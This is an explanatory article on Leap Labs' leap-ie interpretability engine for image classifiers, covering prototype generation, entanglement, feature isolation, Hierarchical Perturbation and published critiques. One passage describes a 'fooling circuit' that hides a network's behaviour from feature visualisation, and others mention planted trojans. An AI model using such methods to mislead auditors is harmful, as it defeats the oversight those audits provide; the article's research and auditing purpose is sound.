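# Leap Labs' interpretability engine: how it works and what tests of it showed

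## What Leap Labs offered, and to whom

The Leap Labs interpretability engine is software for finding out what an image classifier has learned. Interpretability is the study of what trained models have learned and how they arrive at their outputs. Jessica Rumbelow, a machine-learning researcher, founded the startup Leap Labs with Jugal Patel in 2023. The company announced the engine that year and released it as a Python package, leap-ie, with a web dashboard. The engine generates a picture of each class, reports which classes share features, and marks the parts of an image that led to a prediction. It doesn't need training images to generate the pictures.

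### Classifiers, and the faults that accuracy hides

An image classifier is a model that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. ResNet-18, the network in most of leap-ie's examples, has a thousand classes, including tench and great white shark. The classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%.

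The other component is the gradient, a calculation of how a small change to each pixel would change a model's output. (In training, engineers compute the gradient for the model's internal weights instead, and adjust the weights to reduce its errors.) In *ML Interpretability*, a video tutorial that Leap Labs sponsored, the presenter takes a photograph of a fish and, without changing the classifier, repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that favours "volcano". The classifier ends up labelling the picture a volcano, while a person still sees the same fish. Leap Labs' engine uses the same calculation to build an image from scratch.

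Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, images kept back from training. Those images tend to come from the same source as the training images and share its quirks. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in the world. If the pattern is also in the test set, a classifier that depends on it will score as well as one that has learned patterns that hold in the world.

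Leap Labs' *Leap Interpretability Engine*, the package's documentation page, gives the example of a model that diagnoses cancer from biopsy slides and may have learned to respond to lab markings on the slides instead of the shape of the cells. Testing the model on slides from the same laboratory would never reveal this. The problem might show up on slides from a laboratory that marks them differently, but by then the model could be in use.

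The tutorial works through another case, using a notebook from Leap Labs' website. A model trained to sort pictures into "tank" and "no tank" gave a photograph of a tank a 98% probability of containing one. The picture that the engine generated for "tank" was a grey, cloud-like texture with no tank in it. The presenter then ran the engine on the photograph, and it marked the sky and perhaps the ground, but not the tank, as the parts the model was using. The presenter said the tanks in the training photographs had stood under cloudy skies. After the model was retrained on more varied pictures, the same check marked the tank. Leap Labs paid for the video and supplied the case, so the example illustrates the intended use but is poor evidence of how often the engine would catch a fault that hadn't been chosen in advance.

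### The announcement

In its company profile, Leap Labs traces the idea to 2019, when Rumbelow was building AI systems for pathology, wondered what they had learned from their training data, and found the existing interpretability methods disappointing. Her PhD was in model-agnostic interpretability, according to *Jessica Rumbelow*, a profile by MATS, the AI safety training programme she attended in 2022. ARM Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow*, a grant record, lists $195,000 of seed funding dated April 14, 2023, for a research organisation that would automate interpretability methods "for diverse models" and support itself through commercial applications.

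In its public announcement, Leap Labs promised "a universal interpretability engine" that "takes in a model, or ideally a model and its training dataset", and returns human-readable explanations of what the model "knows". Under the company's own rules, its algorithms should give consistent outputs whatever their random starting point, and should assume as little as possible about a model's architecture or type of data. Every setting should have a theoretical justification, and nobody should tweak a method until the result looks sensible. The released package did not meet that last rule. Its documentation advises users to experiment with the setting that controls visual noise, because the right value depends on the architecture and "is hard for us to predict".

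The aims were broad for a company that was still looking for investors:

- **Audits.** Leap Labs expected governments and companies to start regulating and auditing powerful models, and wanted those audits to rest on its own methods.
- **Failure modes.** It planned to show in public how fragile powerful general-purpose systems were, and so to slow their development. Eventually it hoped to have a safety-focused interpretability system in use at every leading AI lab.
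- **Science.** It wanted to speed up narrow systems, by extracting the patterns that models find in datasets too large for people to read. The announcement called this "an important side quest".

Commenters asked how Leap Labs, a for-profit company, would earn money. Rumbelow answered that it would probably sell access to the engine through an API, which lets a customer's software call the company's, with free or subsidised access for some researchers. The alternative she gave was to publish all the code and charge for a hosted version with support. She had not settled on a licence.

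The sharpest objection was to the scientific aim. One commenter saw no motivation for it, thought it might be harmful, and knew of almost no cases where interpretability work on deep learning had produced useful knowledge about a subject. Rumbelow replied that the company meant only narrow systems, gave three published examples, and described trained models as lenses for reading data that people couldn't otherwise understand. The commenter then changed their mind and thought the idea might be quite useful.

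### The package

The first version of leap-ie appeared on September 7, 2023, according to piwheels' *leap-ie*, a release listing from a site that builds Python packages for the Raspberry Pi. Leap Labs released 33 versions by the end of that year.

To use the package, a developer installs it, signs in to Leap Labs' web app to create an API key, and calls one function, `engine.generate`. Without sample images, the function generates prototypes, which are images synthesised to give one class the highest possible score. If the developer supplies sample images, it only marks the parts of each image that the model uses.

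| Argument | What the user supplies | Required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `project_name` | a name for the logs | yes |
| `model` | the classifier itself | yes |
| `class_list` | the names of its classes, in order | yes |
| `config` | the API key and any settings | yes |
| `target_classes` | which classes to examine | no |
| `preprocessing` | the function that prepares images for the model | no |
| `samples` | images to explain | no |
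| `device` | the hardware to run on | no |
| `mode` | PyTorch or TensorFlow | no |

The model has to accept a batch of images and return logits. If it returns probabilities or some other structure, the developer writes a short wrapper. The package supports PyTorch and TensorFlow, the standard libraries for building neural networks. Developers without their own model could load any image classifier from torchvision, PyTorch's collection of vision models, or fetch one by name from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

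Each call returns a table and a set of numerical arrays. They hold the prototypes, the entanglements (Leap Labs' word for classes that share features as the model represents them) and the feature isolations, which mark the parts of an image that count towards a given class. Users could view the results in a notebook, but Leap Labs encouraged them to use its own dashboard or Weights & Biases, a service that many machine-learning teams use to log experiments. The computation seems to have run on the user's hardware. The tutorial's presenter first switched on a GPU in an online notebook, and said that two prototypes would take between 25 seconds and a minute.

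The licensing looks closer to Rumbelow's first option than to open source. The last release consists of 24 files, each prebuilt for a particular Python version and operating system, with no source archive, and the engine requires a key. The documentation doesn't list a price.

### The intended users

Leap Labs never published a list of customers for the engine, but its examples give a fair idea of the intended users. The documentation is for Python programmers who have a trained classifier and are about to deploy it. Besides the biopsy model, it mentions an age classifier, an animal classifier and a joke about hot dogs. An early edition of Leap Labs' *Leap Interpretability Engine*, for version 0.0.8 of September 2023, also includes a tip, labelled "VERY experimental", for models trained on brain scans, where the position of a feature matters. Medical imaging recurs in the examples, as one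 would expect from Rumbelow's background.

The company also presented the engine to developers in person. Patel showed the dashboard at the San Francisco headquarters of the software company MindsDB, and the engineer Robbie McCorkell spoke at a meetup called AI Tinkerers. The abstract for a demonstration there, AI Tinkerers' *Leap Labs*, makes the two claims that set the product apart: its methods are "model agnostic" and need no access to the original training data.

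### "Model-agnostic"

This label can apply to a method that works on any architecture. Many researchers reserve it for methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs. Such a method would work on a commercial service that takes an image and returns a classification, even though the model stays hidden on the company's servers.

In its looser sense, the label fits the engine. In the documentation's examples, the same call handles both a convolutional network (ResNet-18), which scans an image with small filters, and a vision transformer (an age classifier), which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another.

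It does not meet the stricter standard, because generating prototypes requires the model's weights. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), a report on a contest in finding planted faults, includes an entry by Arush Tagade and Rumbelow. They describe the method as feature synthesis that maximises a logit by default. To do that, the software has to trace the logit back through every layer to the pixels, so it needs the model and its weights loaded in memory.

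A user of a prediction-only service could in principle estimate the gradient by trial, if the service returned scores as well as labels. A standard input has 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 values, and changing them one at a time would take that many queries for a single step. The documentation's default of 1,500 steps would therefore take about 226 million queries. More efficient methods need fewer queries, but Leap Labs documented no mode that used them.

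This matters most for the audits the company hoped for. Developers have the weights of their own models, but an outside auditor often has access only to the service and could not have used leap-ie unless the developer handed over the model.

### "No training data"

The method is data-independent in the sense that the engine can run without the model's training or test images. The `samples` argument is empty by default, so prototype generation starts from a blank or random image. A team could therefore examine a model it had downloaded, or one trained on private medical records.

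Some knowledge of the data still helps. Leap Labs recommends supplying the preprocessing function that the model normally uses, and suggests starting from the average of the expected images. The person looking at a prototype also has to be able to interpret it, for example by knowing that lab markings have no bearing on cancer. In the tank case, the presenter needed a real photograph to check the suspicion and new pictures to fix the model.

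### "Universal"

This promise was the furthest from what the product did. Version 0.0.8 supported "image classification models only", and the last release has the same restriction in the same words. That excludes language models, models for tables or sound, and vision models that locate objects instead of naming a class. Before founding the company, Rumbelow had applied the underlying idea to language models by searching for prompts that made a chosen next word as likely as possible, but the documentation describes no such feature. In later versions the engine is in a part of the package named `vision`, which suggests that Leap Labs had other parts in mind.

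### From models to data

Releases slowed in 2024 to seven, the last of which, version 0.3.2, came out on June 4. PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, still lists it for download, with no notice of withdrawal. It is unclear whether Leap Labs still issues keys or accepts old ones, and the package is of little use without a working key.

By 2025 Leap Labs' side project had become its business. In a pitch to a startup conference, the company described training models on scientific data and then using interpretability to find out what they had learned, beginning with agricultural biology and materials science. It reported 11 collaborations and first negotiations over an industry pilot. Its product was now the Discovery Engine. In *Benchmarking the Discovery Engine*, a paper from the company, Foxabbott, Tagade and colleagues (2025) explain that the engine deliberately avoids pre-trained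 models and trains its own on each dataset, so that its findings come only from that data. It produces a list of patterns, each a set of conditions that goes with a change in some outcome. In a set of blood tests, for instance, it linked hepatitis C to high values of one liver enzyme combined with a specific middle range of another.

In 2023, leap-ie customers supplied a finished model and needed no data. The Discovery Engine instead analyzes customers' data and doesn't require a model. Leap Labs kept Rumbelow's early plan to charge for API access. Disco, the Discovery Engine's Python package, runs analyses for free if the user lets the company publish the results, and private runs are sold at ten cents a credit. It accepts only tables, not images.

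## How the engine generates a class prototype

To make a prototype, the engine starts with an image that shows nothing in particular and changes the pixels, over hundreds of steps, to raise the logit of one class. Leap Labs released the package without source code, so the fullest account of the method is *Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023). The package's settings correspond to the parts of the algorithm in that paper, though some defaults differ.

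The method is a form of feature visualisation, the older family of methods that synthesise an input to excite a chosen part of a network. These methods share a simple update, which *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives as:

*x* ← *x* + *η* · ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x*

Here *x* is the image, *f*(*x*) is the activation (the number that the chosen part of the network outputs), the fraction is the gradient, and *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The update works on any network whose gradients can be computed. But it finds only a local maximum, an image whose activation no small change would increase, so the result can depend on the starting image and the settings.

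Without further constraints, the result is noise that raises the logit but means nothing to a person, much like the changes that caused the tutorial's fish to be classified as a "volcano". Most of Leap Labs' algorithm is there to prevent this.

### The algorithm

For a classifier trained on ImageNet, the standard photograph collection behind ResNet-18's thousand classes, the procedure in the paper runs as follows:

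1. The program fills a 224 × 224 colour image with random values between 0 and 1.
2. It adjusts the image until the classifier gives every class a roughly equal chance. This produces a neutral baseline. In the package, this step is optional.
3. It scales the image by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3, rotates it by up to 180 degrees, and shifts it by up to half its width and height. It also normalises the pixel values in the way the classifier expects.
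4. It runs the image through the classifier and computes a loss, a number that the procedure tries to make as small as possible. The loss is the negative of the target class's logit plus a penalty on differences between adjacent pixels.
5. It traces the loss back to the pixels and changes each of them slightly to reduce it. Then it repeats steps 3 to 5 with a new random transformation, for 512 updates in all.

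The random transformations discourage noise that raises the logit only when every pixel is in exactly the right place. A pattern must still raise the logit after the program turns, moves and resizes it, which favours shapes and textures that the classifier recognises in many positions.

Leap Labs' documentation describes a prototype as the input that maximises the probability of a class. The paper's loss uses the class's logit instead, and a higher logit doesn't always mean a higher probability. The loss doesn't push down the other classes' logits, so an image could reach a very high logit for "cat" and an even higher one for "dog".

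Tagade and Rumbelow's formal definition also requires a prototype's internal activations to stay close to those that natural images produce. The loss has no term for this, and they relied on the choice of transformations instead.

### What the pixel penalty does

The penalty can change which image scores highest. For example, a 2 × 2 grey checkerboard with invented pixel values of 0.2 and 0.8 has four pairs of adjacent pixels, each differing by 0.6, for a total of 2.4. The total for a flat image is 0.

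| Image | Logit | Total difference | Loss at weight 0 | Loss at weight 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checkerboard | 12 | 2.4 | −12 | −9.6 |
| Flat patch | 10.5 | 0 | −10.5 | −10.5 |

The optimization favors the pattern with the lower loss, which is the checkerboard when there is no penalty. At a penalty weight of 1, the flat patch has the lower loss, even though its logit is also lower. The two losses are equal at a weight of 0.625.

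Tagade and Rumbelow don't give the exact formula for their penalty, and absolute differences are the simplest version. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) describes the same kind of term, total variation, as a way to keep the search near realistic images. But the penalty falls on all fine detail, so along with meaningless speckle it would discourage the mesh of a mosquito net, one of the classes in Leap Labs' examples.

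### The difference from Lucent

Tagade and Rumbelow compared their method with Lucent, a PyTorch library that implements the feature visualisation method Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published in 2017. Lucent also starts from a random image and applies random transformations, but it represents the image as a sum of waves (the Fourier basis) and adjusts the waves instead of the pixels. Each adjustment affects the whole image, and this representation dampens fine patterns without a separate penalty.

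Leap Labs' method optimises the pixels directly and adds the balanced baseline and the penalty. It also applies transformations that the researchers chose using a measure of natural internal activity. A prototype always represents an output class, whereas researchers often use Lucent to study units deep inside a network.

Leap Labs worked on raw pixels to assume as little as possible about what images look like. In a later paper, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), Tagade and Rumbelow accept that stronger assumptions might make the features easier to recognise, but they worry that these assumptions could also add plausible details that the model never learned.

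### Settings and defaults

Users control the procedure through a configuration dictionary. Leap Labs changed several of the defaults between Leap Labs' documentation for version 0.0.2 and that for the last release, 0.3.2:

| Setting | What it controls | 0.0.2 | 0.0.8 | 0.3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `hf_weight` | weight of the penalty on adjacent-pixel differences | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `transform` | size of the random transformations | xl | xl | xl |
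| `use_baseline` | whether to make the balanced baseline first | no | no | no |
| `diversity_weight` | pressure for several prototypes of one class to differ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `max_steps` | number of updates | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| `lr` | learning rate | 0.05 | 0.005 | automatic search |

The values in the last column come from the configuration block in Leap Labs' documentation for 0.3.2. A list further down the same page gives 1 for `hf_weight` and 1,000 for `max_steps`, probably left over from earlier versions. If the block is right, the last release had no pixel penalty unless the user turned it on, so by default only the transformations suppressed noise. Without the penalty, the checkerboard in the example above would score better.

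The default run also differs from the paper's method by skipping the balanced baseline and starting from a blank image instead of a random one. Leap Labs recommended the baseline to keep the starting image from biasing the prototypes, but left it off by default, noting that it takes longer.

The diversity setting matters because one image can't show everything that raises a logit. In Leap Labs' instructions for version 0.0.8, a user who lists the same class three times gets three prototypes, and a higher `diversity_weight` makes them differ more. Leap Labs labelled this option experimental. Tagade and Rumbelow used it in their competition entry, where they also replaced plain logit maximisation with an objective based on cosine similarity, a measure of whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. They explain in the report by Casper and colleagues that maximising the logit tended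 to hide subtle features behind stronger ones, and that the new objective still did this to some degree. If a feature is missing from a default prototype, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

The advice on `hf_weight` most clearly breaks the company's rule that every setting should have a theoretical justification. Leap Labs told users to start at zero, raise the value if the prototype looked noisy and lower it if it looked blurry, and compared this to focusing binoculars. Unlike someone focusing binoculars, a user who doesn't yet know what a model has learned can't tell when the picture is right, because they have nothing to compare it with.

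The transformations have a better basis, since the researchers tested 125 combinations of scaling, rotation and shifting and kept the one that scored best for natural internal activity. This is still a test of what works in practice, and the company had said in *Introducing Leap Labs, an AI interpretability startup* that such tests were not enough. The top five combinations also scored almost the same, between 0.560 and 0.564, although their maximum rotations ranged from 30 to 180 degrees.

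### The objection: unnatural activity inside the network

An image can have a high logit without showing how the classifier handles photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1, an older image classifier, in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). They used Lucent to generate ten images for each of ten ImageNet classes, then compared the activations in each layer with those produced by photographs of the same class. If a generated "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate much the same units as a photograph of a cat.

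Geirhos and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to calculate what Tagade and Rumbelow call path similarity. For each image, they ranked the units in a layer from least to most active, then compared the rankings between images. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated rankings score 0. They then rescaled the results so that photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0.

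Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the generated images scored about 0, meaning that a generated cat was no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza was. Similarity rose only in the last third. To check whether any unusual image would score this low, the researchers tested photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes. Photographs of the same object still matched each other far better than the generated images matched photographs, except in the last few layers.

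Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations meaningless. They built a "fooling circuit", a small group of extra units with a detector that told photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy. In their example, the altered output unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a donut. When they used such circuits to shuffle the visualisations for the whole last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They concluded that outside auditors can't rely on feature visualisation for a model they didn't train, and audits of that kind were among Leap Labs' first aims.

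Knowing which inputs give a function its highest and lowest values reveals little about its values elsewhere. The researchers also proved that, for neural networks in general, another network can have exactly the same extremes and behave very differently in between. Someone who knew only the extremes could not be sure of predicting the other values any better than by always guessing the midpoint between the two extremes.

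Tagade and Rumbelow replied that test sets have the same weakness, because two models can perform alike on a test set and differ on a future image. They reasonably recommend prototypes as a complement to testing. But their comparison favors prototypes, because a random sample of test images, unlike a single extreme input, supports a statistical estimate of performance on similar images.

### Leap Labs' experiment

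Tagade and Rumbelow responded mainly by running the path-similarity test on their own images. They picked 11 ImageNet classes at random and collected 100 photographs of each. For each class, they averaged the photographs' activations in every layer of ResNet-18 and InceptionV1. They then measured how closely that average matched the prototype, the individual photographs of the class, and photographs of other classes.

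They also set two criteria, both of which require a prototype to lie closer to the class average than individual photographs do. One measures closeness by rank correlation and the other by L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between activations. The L1 distance is useful because rank correlation ignores magnitude. An image that excited every unit ten times as strongly as a photograph would still get a perfect rank score.

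| Result | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average path similarity, prototypes | 0.54 ± 0.06 | 0.56 ± 0.07 |
| Average path similarity, same-class photographs | 0.50 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.05 |
| Average path similarity, other-class photographs | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 0.40 ± 0.06 |
| Layers meeting the rank criterion | 38 of 67 (57%) | 147 of 224 (66%) |
| Layers meeting the distance criterion | 55 of 67 (82%) | 150 of 223 (67%) |

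On average, the prototypes matched the class average slightly better than real photographs did, but the margins of 0.04 and 0.06 are no larger than the spread of the prototypes' scores. The prototypes did not meet the formal rank criterion, which applies to every layer, in 43% of ResNet-18's layers and 34% of InceptionV1's.

### How well the experiment answers the objection

The most persuasive figures are the ones for Lucent. The paper shows both methods' images for three classes in ResNet-18:

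| Class | Prototype | Lucent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mosquito net | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Alaskan malamute | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Flute | 0.54 | 0.31 |

All three Lucent images scored below the 0.41 average for photographs of *other* classes. This agrees with what Geirhos and colleagues found and suggests that the fault lies at least partly in how Lucent builds its images. Tagade and Rumbelow blame the Fourier basis, but their method differs from Lucent in several other ways, and they published no experiment that changed one thing at a time.

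The comparison with photographs is weaker. The researchers had chosen the transformations on ResNet-18, using the same rank measure and the average activations of 100 natural goldfish images from the training set. Goldfish was not among the 11 test classes, so they didn't tune on the test itself, but a good score on ResNet-18 is partly what they had selected for. InceptionV1 is the fairer test, and the prototypes did slightly better there, which counts in the method's favour. (The tuning also means that real images went into the design of a "data-independent" method, even if its users need none.)

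Using an average is a more basic problem. Suppose that one photograph excites two units at 4 and 0, and another excites them at 0 and 4. The average is 2 and 2. Each photograph is at an L1 distance of 4 from this average, while a composite that excites both units at 2 is at distance 0, even though neither photograph excites them that way. A prototype that combines many typical features of a class may be closer to the average than real photographs are for the same reason. The photographs did, however, have a small advantage, because each contributed 1% of the average it was measured against. Geirhos and colleagues had compared individual images with one another, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

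Tagade and Rumbelow intended a prototype to summarise a class, so being close to the average is useful. That closeness does not show that the network processes the prototype as it would a photograph.

Even a perfect score on the path-similarity test would not show whether prototypes expose spurious correlations, which is what Leap Labs' customers care about most. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A unit may respond only to the grass, while its visualisation shows a realistic cow in a field. That picture would pass the test without revealing the spurious correlation. Checking whether prototypes expose such faults requires a different kind of test, such as the paper's own study of academic gowns.

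Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge that they don't address fooling circuits. This hardly matters to a developer examining an honestly built model, but an outside auditor would need a way to deal with them.

### Feature visualisation since 2023

*Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), a study of models that analyse pathology slides, still generates its class images by maximising a target logit. Other researchers maximise something other than the logit, or optimise something other than raw pixels.

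In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) adjust an image until the distribution of activations in selected layers matches that of real reference images. This optimises directly for natural internal activity, which Tagade and Rumbelow pursued only through their choice of transformations. To test whether the images were recognisable, Görgün and colleagues classified them with CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. For images generated from ResNet-50, CLIP classified 66.6% of VITAL's correctly and 6.7% of those from a Fourier-based method like Lucent's, compared with 69.1% of real photographs. ResNet-50 itself assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images to the intended class but only 21.3% of the Fourier-based ones, so maximising a logit often failed to make the target class the model's top prediction.

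In a study with 58 people, participants also described VITAL's images more accurately than those of the other methods. Görgün and colleagues did not test Leap Labs' prototypes, which might have done better than the Fourier-based images. One disadvantage of VITAL is that it needs reference images, normally photographs of the class, while leap-ie does not.

*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) generates prototypes without the classifier's data by using FLUX, an existing image generator. The method leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the numerical form of the text prompts until the pictures strongly activate one chosen channel in the classifier and few others. These prototypes show separate visual concepts, such as a part or a texture, instead of a whole class. They look far more like photographs than pictures made by adjusting noise pixel by pixel, but they also reflect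 what the generator has learned about how things look. Görgün and colleagues warn that with generators of this kind, it is unclear which parts of a picture come from the network under study. Leap Labs had worked on raw pixels to avoid that uncertainty, accepting that its pictures would be less recognisable.

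## How the engine reports entanglement and isolates features

A prototype shows one class, and the user has to judge by eye what is in it. The engine's other two outputs, entanglement and feature isolation, are meant to help with this.

### Entanglement

Leap Labs describes entanglement as a by-product of prototype generation. While the engine builds a prototype, it records which other classes share features with it. An animal classifier will probably show strong entanglement between "cat" and "dog" because both have fur, which the company considers normal. But it calls entanglement that makes no sense in the user's field "a very good indicator" of where the model is likely to misclassify images in use.

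*ML Interpretability* gives examples of expected and suspicious entanglement. Ice cream and frozen yogurt look alike, so a food classifier should entangle them. A classifier that entangles cheesecake with dogs is probably using the wrong features.

Neither the documentation nor the paper by Tagade and Rumbelow gives a formula for entanglement, and the package came without source code. The simplest method would be to run the finished prototype through the classifier and read the logits of the other classes. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this, for a classifier with four classes and a prototype of "cat":

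| Class | Logit | Probability | What a user would expect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 20 | 99.95% | the highest score |
| Dog | 12 | 0.03% | a fairly high score, from fur |
| Lynx | 11 | 0.01% | a fairly high score, from fur and ears |
| Car | −3 | almost 0% | a low score |

These scores are not alarming, but the user would have reason to worry if the scores for "dog" and "car" were swapped. The classifier might then have learned to associate cats with windscreens because many of the cats in the training photographs were sitting on cars.

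The example also shows why the formula matters. "Dog" has a much higher logit than "car", but both have negligible probabilities, so a report that listed only classes above 1% would show no entanglement.

A high second score also doesn't identify the shared feature. The 12 for "dog" might come mostly from fur or mostly from a sofa in the background. It might not come from the cat at all. If the classifier also gives "dog" a 12 for a blank image, the prototype has added nothing to the score. Turning on the optional balanced baseline would help in that case.

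The result could also depend on which prototype the engine starts from. A "cat" prototype full of fur might score high for "dog", while a "dog" prototype dominated by a snout might score low for "cat". Leap Labs doesn't explain whether the engine combines the two scores.

The claim about misclassifications would be easy to test. A researcher could use ImageNet's labelled photographs to count how often ResNet-18 mistakes each class for each other class, then check whether the entangled pairs are the ones it confuses. A fair test would leave out obvious lookalikes such as cats and lynxes, because nobody needs the engine to predict those mistakes. None of the documentation, the paper or Leap Labs' competition entry reports such a test. Tagade and Rumbelow correctly predicted that ResNet-18 would mistake some mortarboards for academic gowns, but they did it by comparing two prototypes by eye.

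The competition report by Casper and colleagues gives some indirect support for the idea. Another team, led by Jieun Yun, was looking for trojans, which are faults planted in a model so that a chosen trigger makes it give a wrong answer. The team reasoned that a trojan may cause the model to confuse the target class with classes that resemble the trigger, even if the trigger and the target look nothing alike. It used these confusions to help choose between candidate triggers. However, Yun's team could compare the faulty model with a clean copy, which leap-ie's users seldom have.

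### Feature isolation

Feature isolation shows whether the "dog" score comes from the fur or the sofa. It uses a mask, a layer over the image, to mark the part that produces the score. The engine optimises the mask in small steps, much as it optimises a prototype, but leaves the image unchanged.

Leap Labs describes two uses:

- **On a prototype**, the mask helps explain why two classes are entangled. In the invented example, the engine would make a mask for "dog" over the "cat" prototype. If the mask covered the fur, the entanglement would be harmless. If it covered the sofa, the classifier would probably be using the background for both animals.
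- **On a user's image**, the mask helps explain one prediction. The engine makes masks for the classes that the user names, or otherwise for the three most probable classes.

The tutorial gives an example of the second use. A food classifier gave a photograph a 98% probability of being frozen yogurt, and the mask for that class covered the yogurt. The mask for "ice cream" covered similar features. The mask for "waffle", a class with a very low probability, covered the berries on top. The presenter suggested that the waffles in the training photographs probably had berries on them, but did not check.

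These are the settings that control the process, with the defaults that Leap Labs lists in the configuration block for version 0.3.2:

| Setting | What it controls | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `isolation` | whether to make masks for entangled classes on prototypes | on |
| `isolate_classes` | which classes to make masks for | none chosen |
| `max_isolate_classes` | how many classes to cover if the user chooses none | 3 |
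| `isolation_lr` | how much the mask changes at each step | 0.05 |
| `isolation_hf_weight` | penalty on fine patterns in the mask | 1 |
| `max_steps` | number of steps, for masks and prototypes alike | 1,500 |

Leap Labs doesn't state the optimisation's objective, and different objectives can give different masks. Suppose a photograph shows two cats, either of which is enough for the classifier to label it "cat". The smallest area that preserves the score needs to include only one cat, but the smallest area whose removal destroys the score has to include both. If the mask covered one cat, a user who didn't know the objective could wrongly conclude that the classifier had made no use of the other.

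The mask also locates a feature without identifying it. In the tank case, the presenter thought the classifier might also be using "the saturation of the picture". Saturation is a property of the whole image, so no mask could separate it from the sky.

### Hierarchical Perturbation

The configuration lists for versions 0.0.2 and 0.3.2 also include a `use_hipe` option, which is off by default and has a blank description. The name almost certainly refers to Hierarchical Perturbation (HiPe), Rumbelow's earlier method for explaining single predictions.

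HiPe produces a saliency map, a heat map of how much each part of an image contributed to an output. It covers up parts of the image and watches what happens to the score. Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, give the procedure:

1. The program divides the image into large, overlapping blocks. For a 224 × 224 image, there are 49 of them, each 56 pixels wide.
2. It replaces one block at a time with the block's average colour, runs the altered image through the model, and records how far the score for the chosen class falls. It counts a rise as zero.
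3. It adds these falls to the map and sets a threshold halfway between the map's lowest and highest values. If the values run from 0 to 0.6, the threshold is 0.3.
4. It splits the areas that reach the threshold into smaller blocks and tests those in the same way. It stops when no area reaches the threshold or the blocks are as small as the method allows.

Writing about a version for text prompts, Rumbelow compared HiPe to "a thresholded binary search" that saves time by ignoring regions that make little difference. She added that the saving depends on how much of the input matters, which nobody knows beforehand. With a badly chosen threshold and a prompt in which every word matters, HiPe could take four times as many runs as testing each piece of text once.

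HiPe needs only a model's inputs and output scores, so it meets a stricter definition of "model-agnostic" than prototype generation does. An outside auditor could use it on any service that returns scores. For a 224 × 224 image, testing every block at every size would take only 1,235 queries.

Cooper and colleagues compared HiPe with other methods on ResNet-50, using photographs from COCO, a collection in which people have marked the objects. Besides speed, they measured pointing accuracy, insertion and deletion. Pointing accuracy is how often the map's highest point falls on the right object. The insertion test reveals the image bit by bit, starting with the parts the map ranks highest, and the score should rise quickly if the map is good. The deletion test removes those parts first, and the score should fall quickly.

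| Method | How it works | Pointing accuracy | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HiPe | covers selected blocks | 54.6% | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| RISE | covers random areas | 55.6% | 0.65 | 0.40 | 25.87 |
| Extremal Perturbation | optimises a mask | 55.7% | 0.63 | 0.45 | 53.4 |
| Grad-CAM | reads activations and gradients inside the network | 57.3% | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
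| Guided backpropagation | traces gradients back to the pixels | 42.1% | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.1 |

HiPe was more than 20 times as fast as RISE and Extremal Perturbation, with similar accuracy. Grad-CAM was faster still and slightly better on two of the three measures, but it needs access to the network's internals.

Extremal Perturbation looks the closest of these methods to leap-ie's default feature isolation, since both optimise a mask. Cooper and colleagues criticised Extremal Perturbation for having many settings that users must tune by trial and error. They also suspected that people smooth their maps mainly because smooth maps look better, and found that smoothing made HiPe slightly less accurate. These criticisms may also apply to leap-ie, whose mask has its own learning rate and, by default, a penalty on fine patterns.

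HiPe covers only one place at a time, so it can miss the combined effect of several features. Suppose a classifier scores a kitchen photograph 10 for "kitchen", 9 if either the oven or the microwave is covered, and 2 if both are. HiPe would record a fall of 1 for each appliance and miss most of the fall of 8 from covering both. RISE can detect such combinations if it uses enough random masks.

HiPe would probably have a related weakness with the tank classifier. The average colour of a patch of cloudy sky is grey, so replacing the patch with its average leaves a patch that still looks like cloudy sky. The classifier's score might hardly change, and HiPe could overlook the feature the classifier depended on.

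### When saliency maps mislead

Leap Labs calls feature isolation on a user's image "similar to saliency mapping". The most serious known failure of saliency maps is that they can look convincing but have little to do with the model's decision. Cooper and colleagues cite earlier studies in which guided backpropagation and a related method, deconvnet, sometimes did no better than an edge detector. The maps could stay the same even when researchers changed the network's later layers, which turn features into a decision. These methods in effect redraw the image, and a redrawn cat looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "cat", so a user has no reason to be suspicious.

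Benchmarks don't reliably detect this. In the table above, guided backpropagation has a better deletion score than HiPe. (The paper gives another method exactly the same insertion and deletion scores, so one set may be a copying error.) The pointing test is also flawed, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge, because it rewards maps that mark what a person would look at. If a classifier recognises fridges partly by the microwave next to them, an accurate map may mark the microwave and be scored as a miss, so the test can penalise a method for revealing a spurious correlation.

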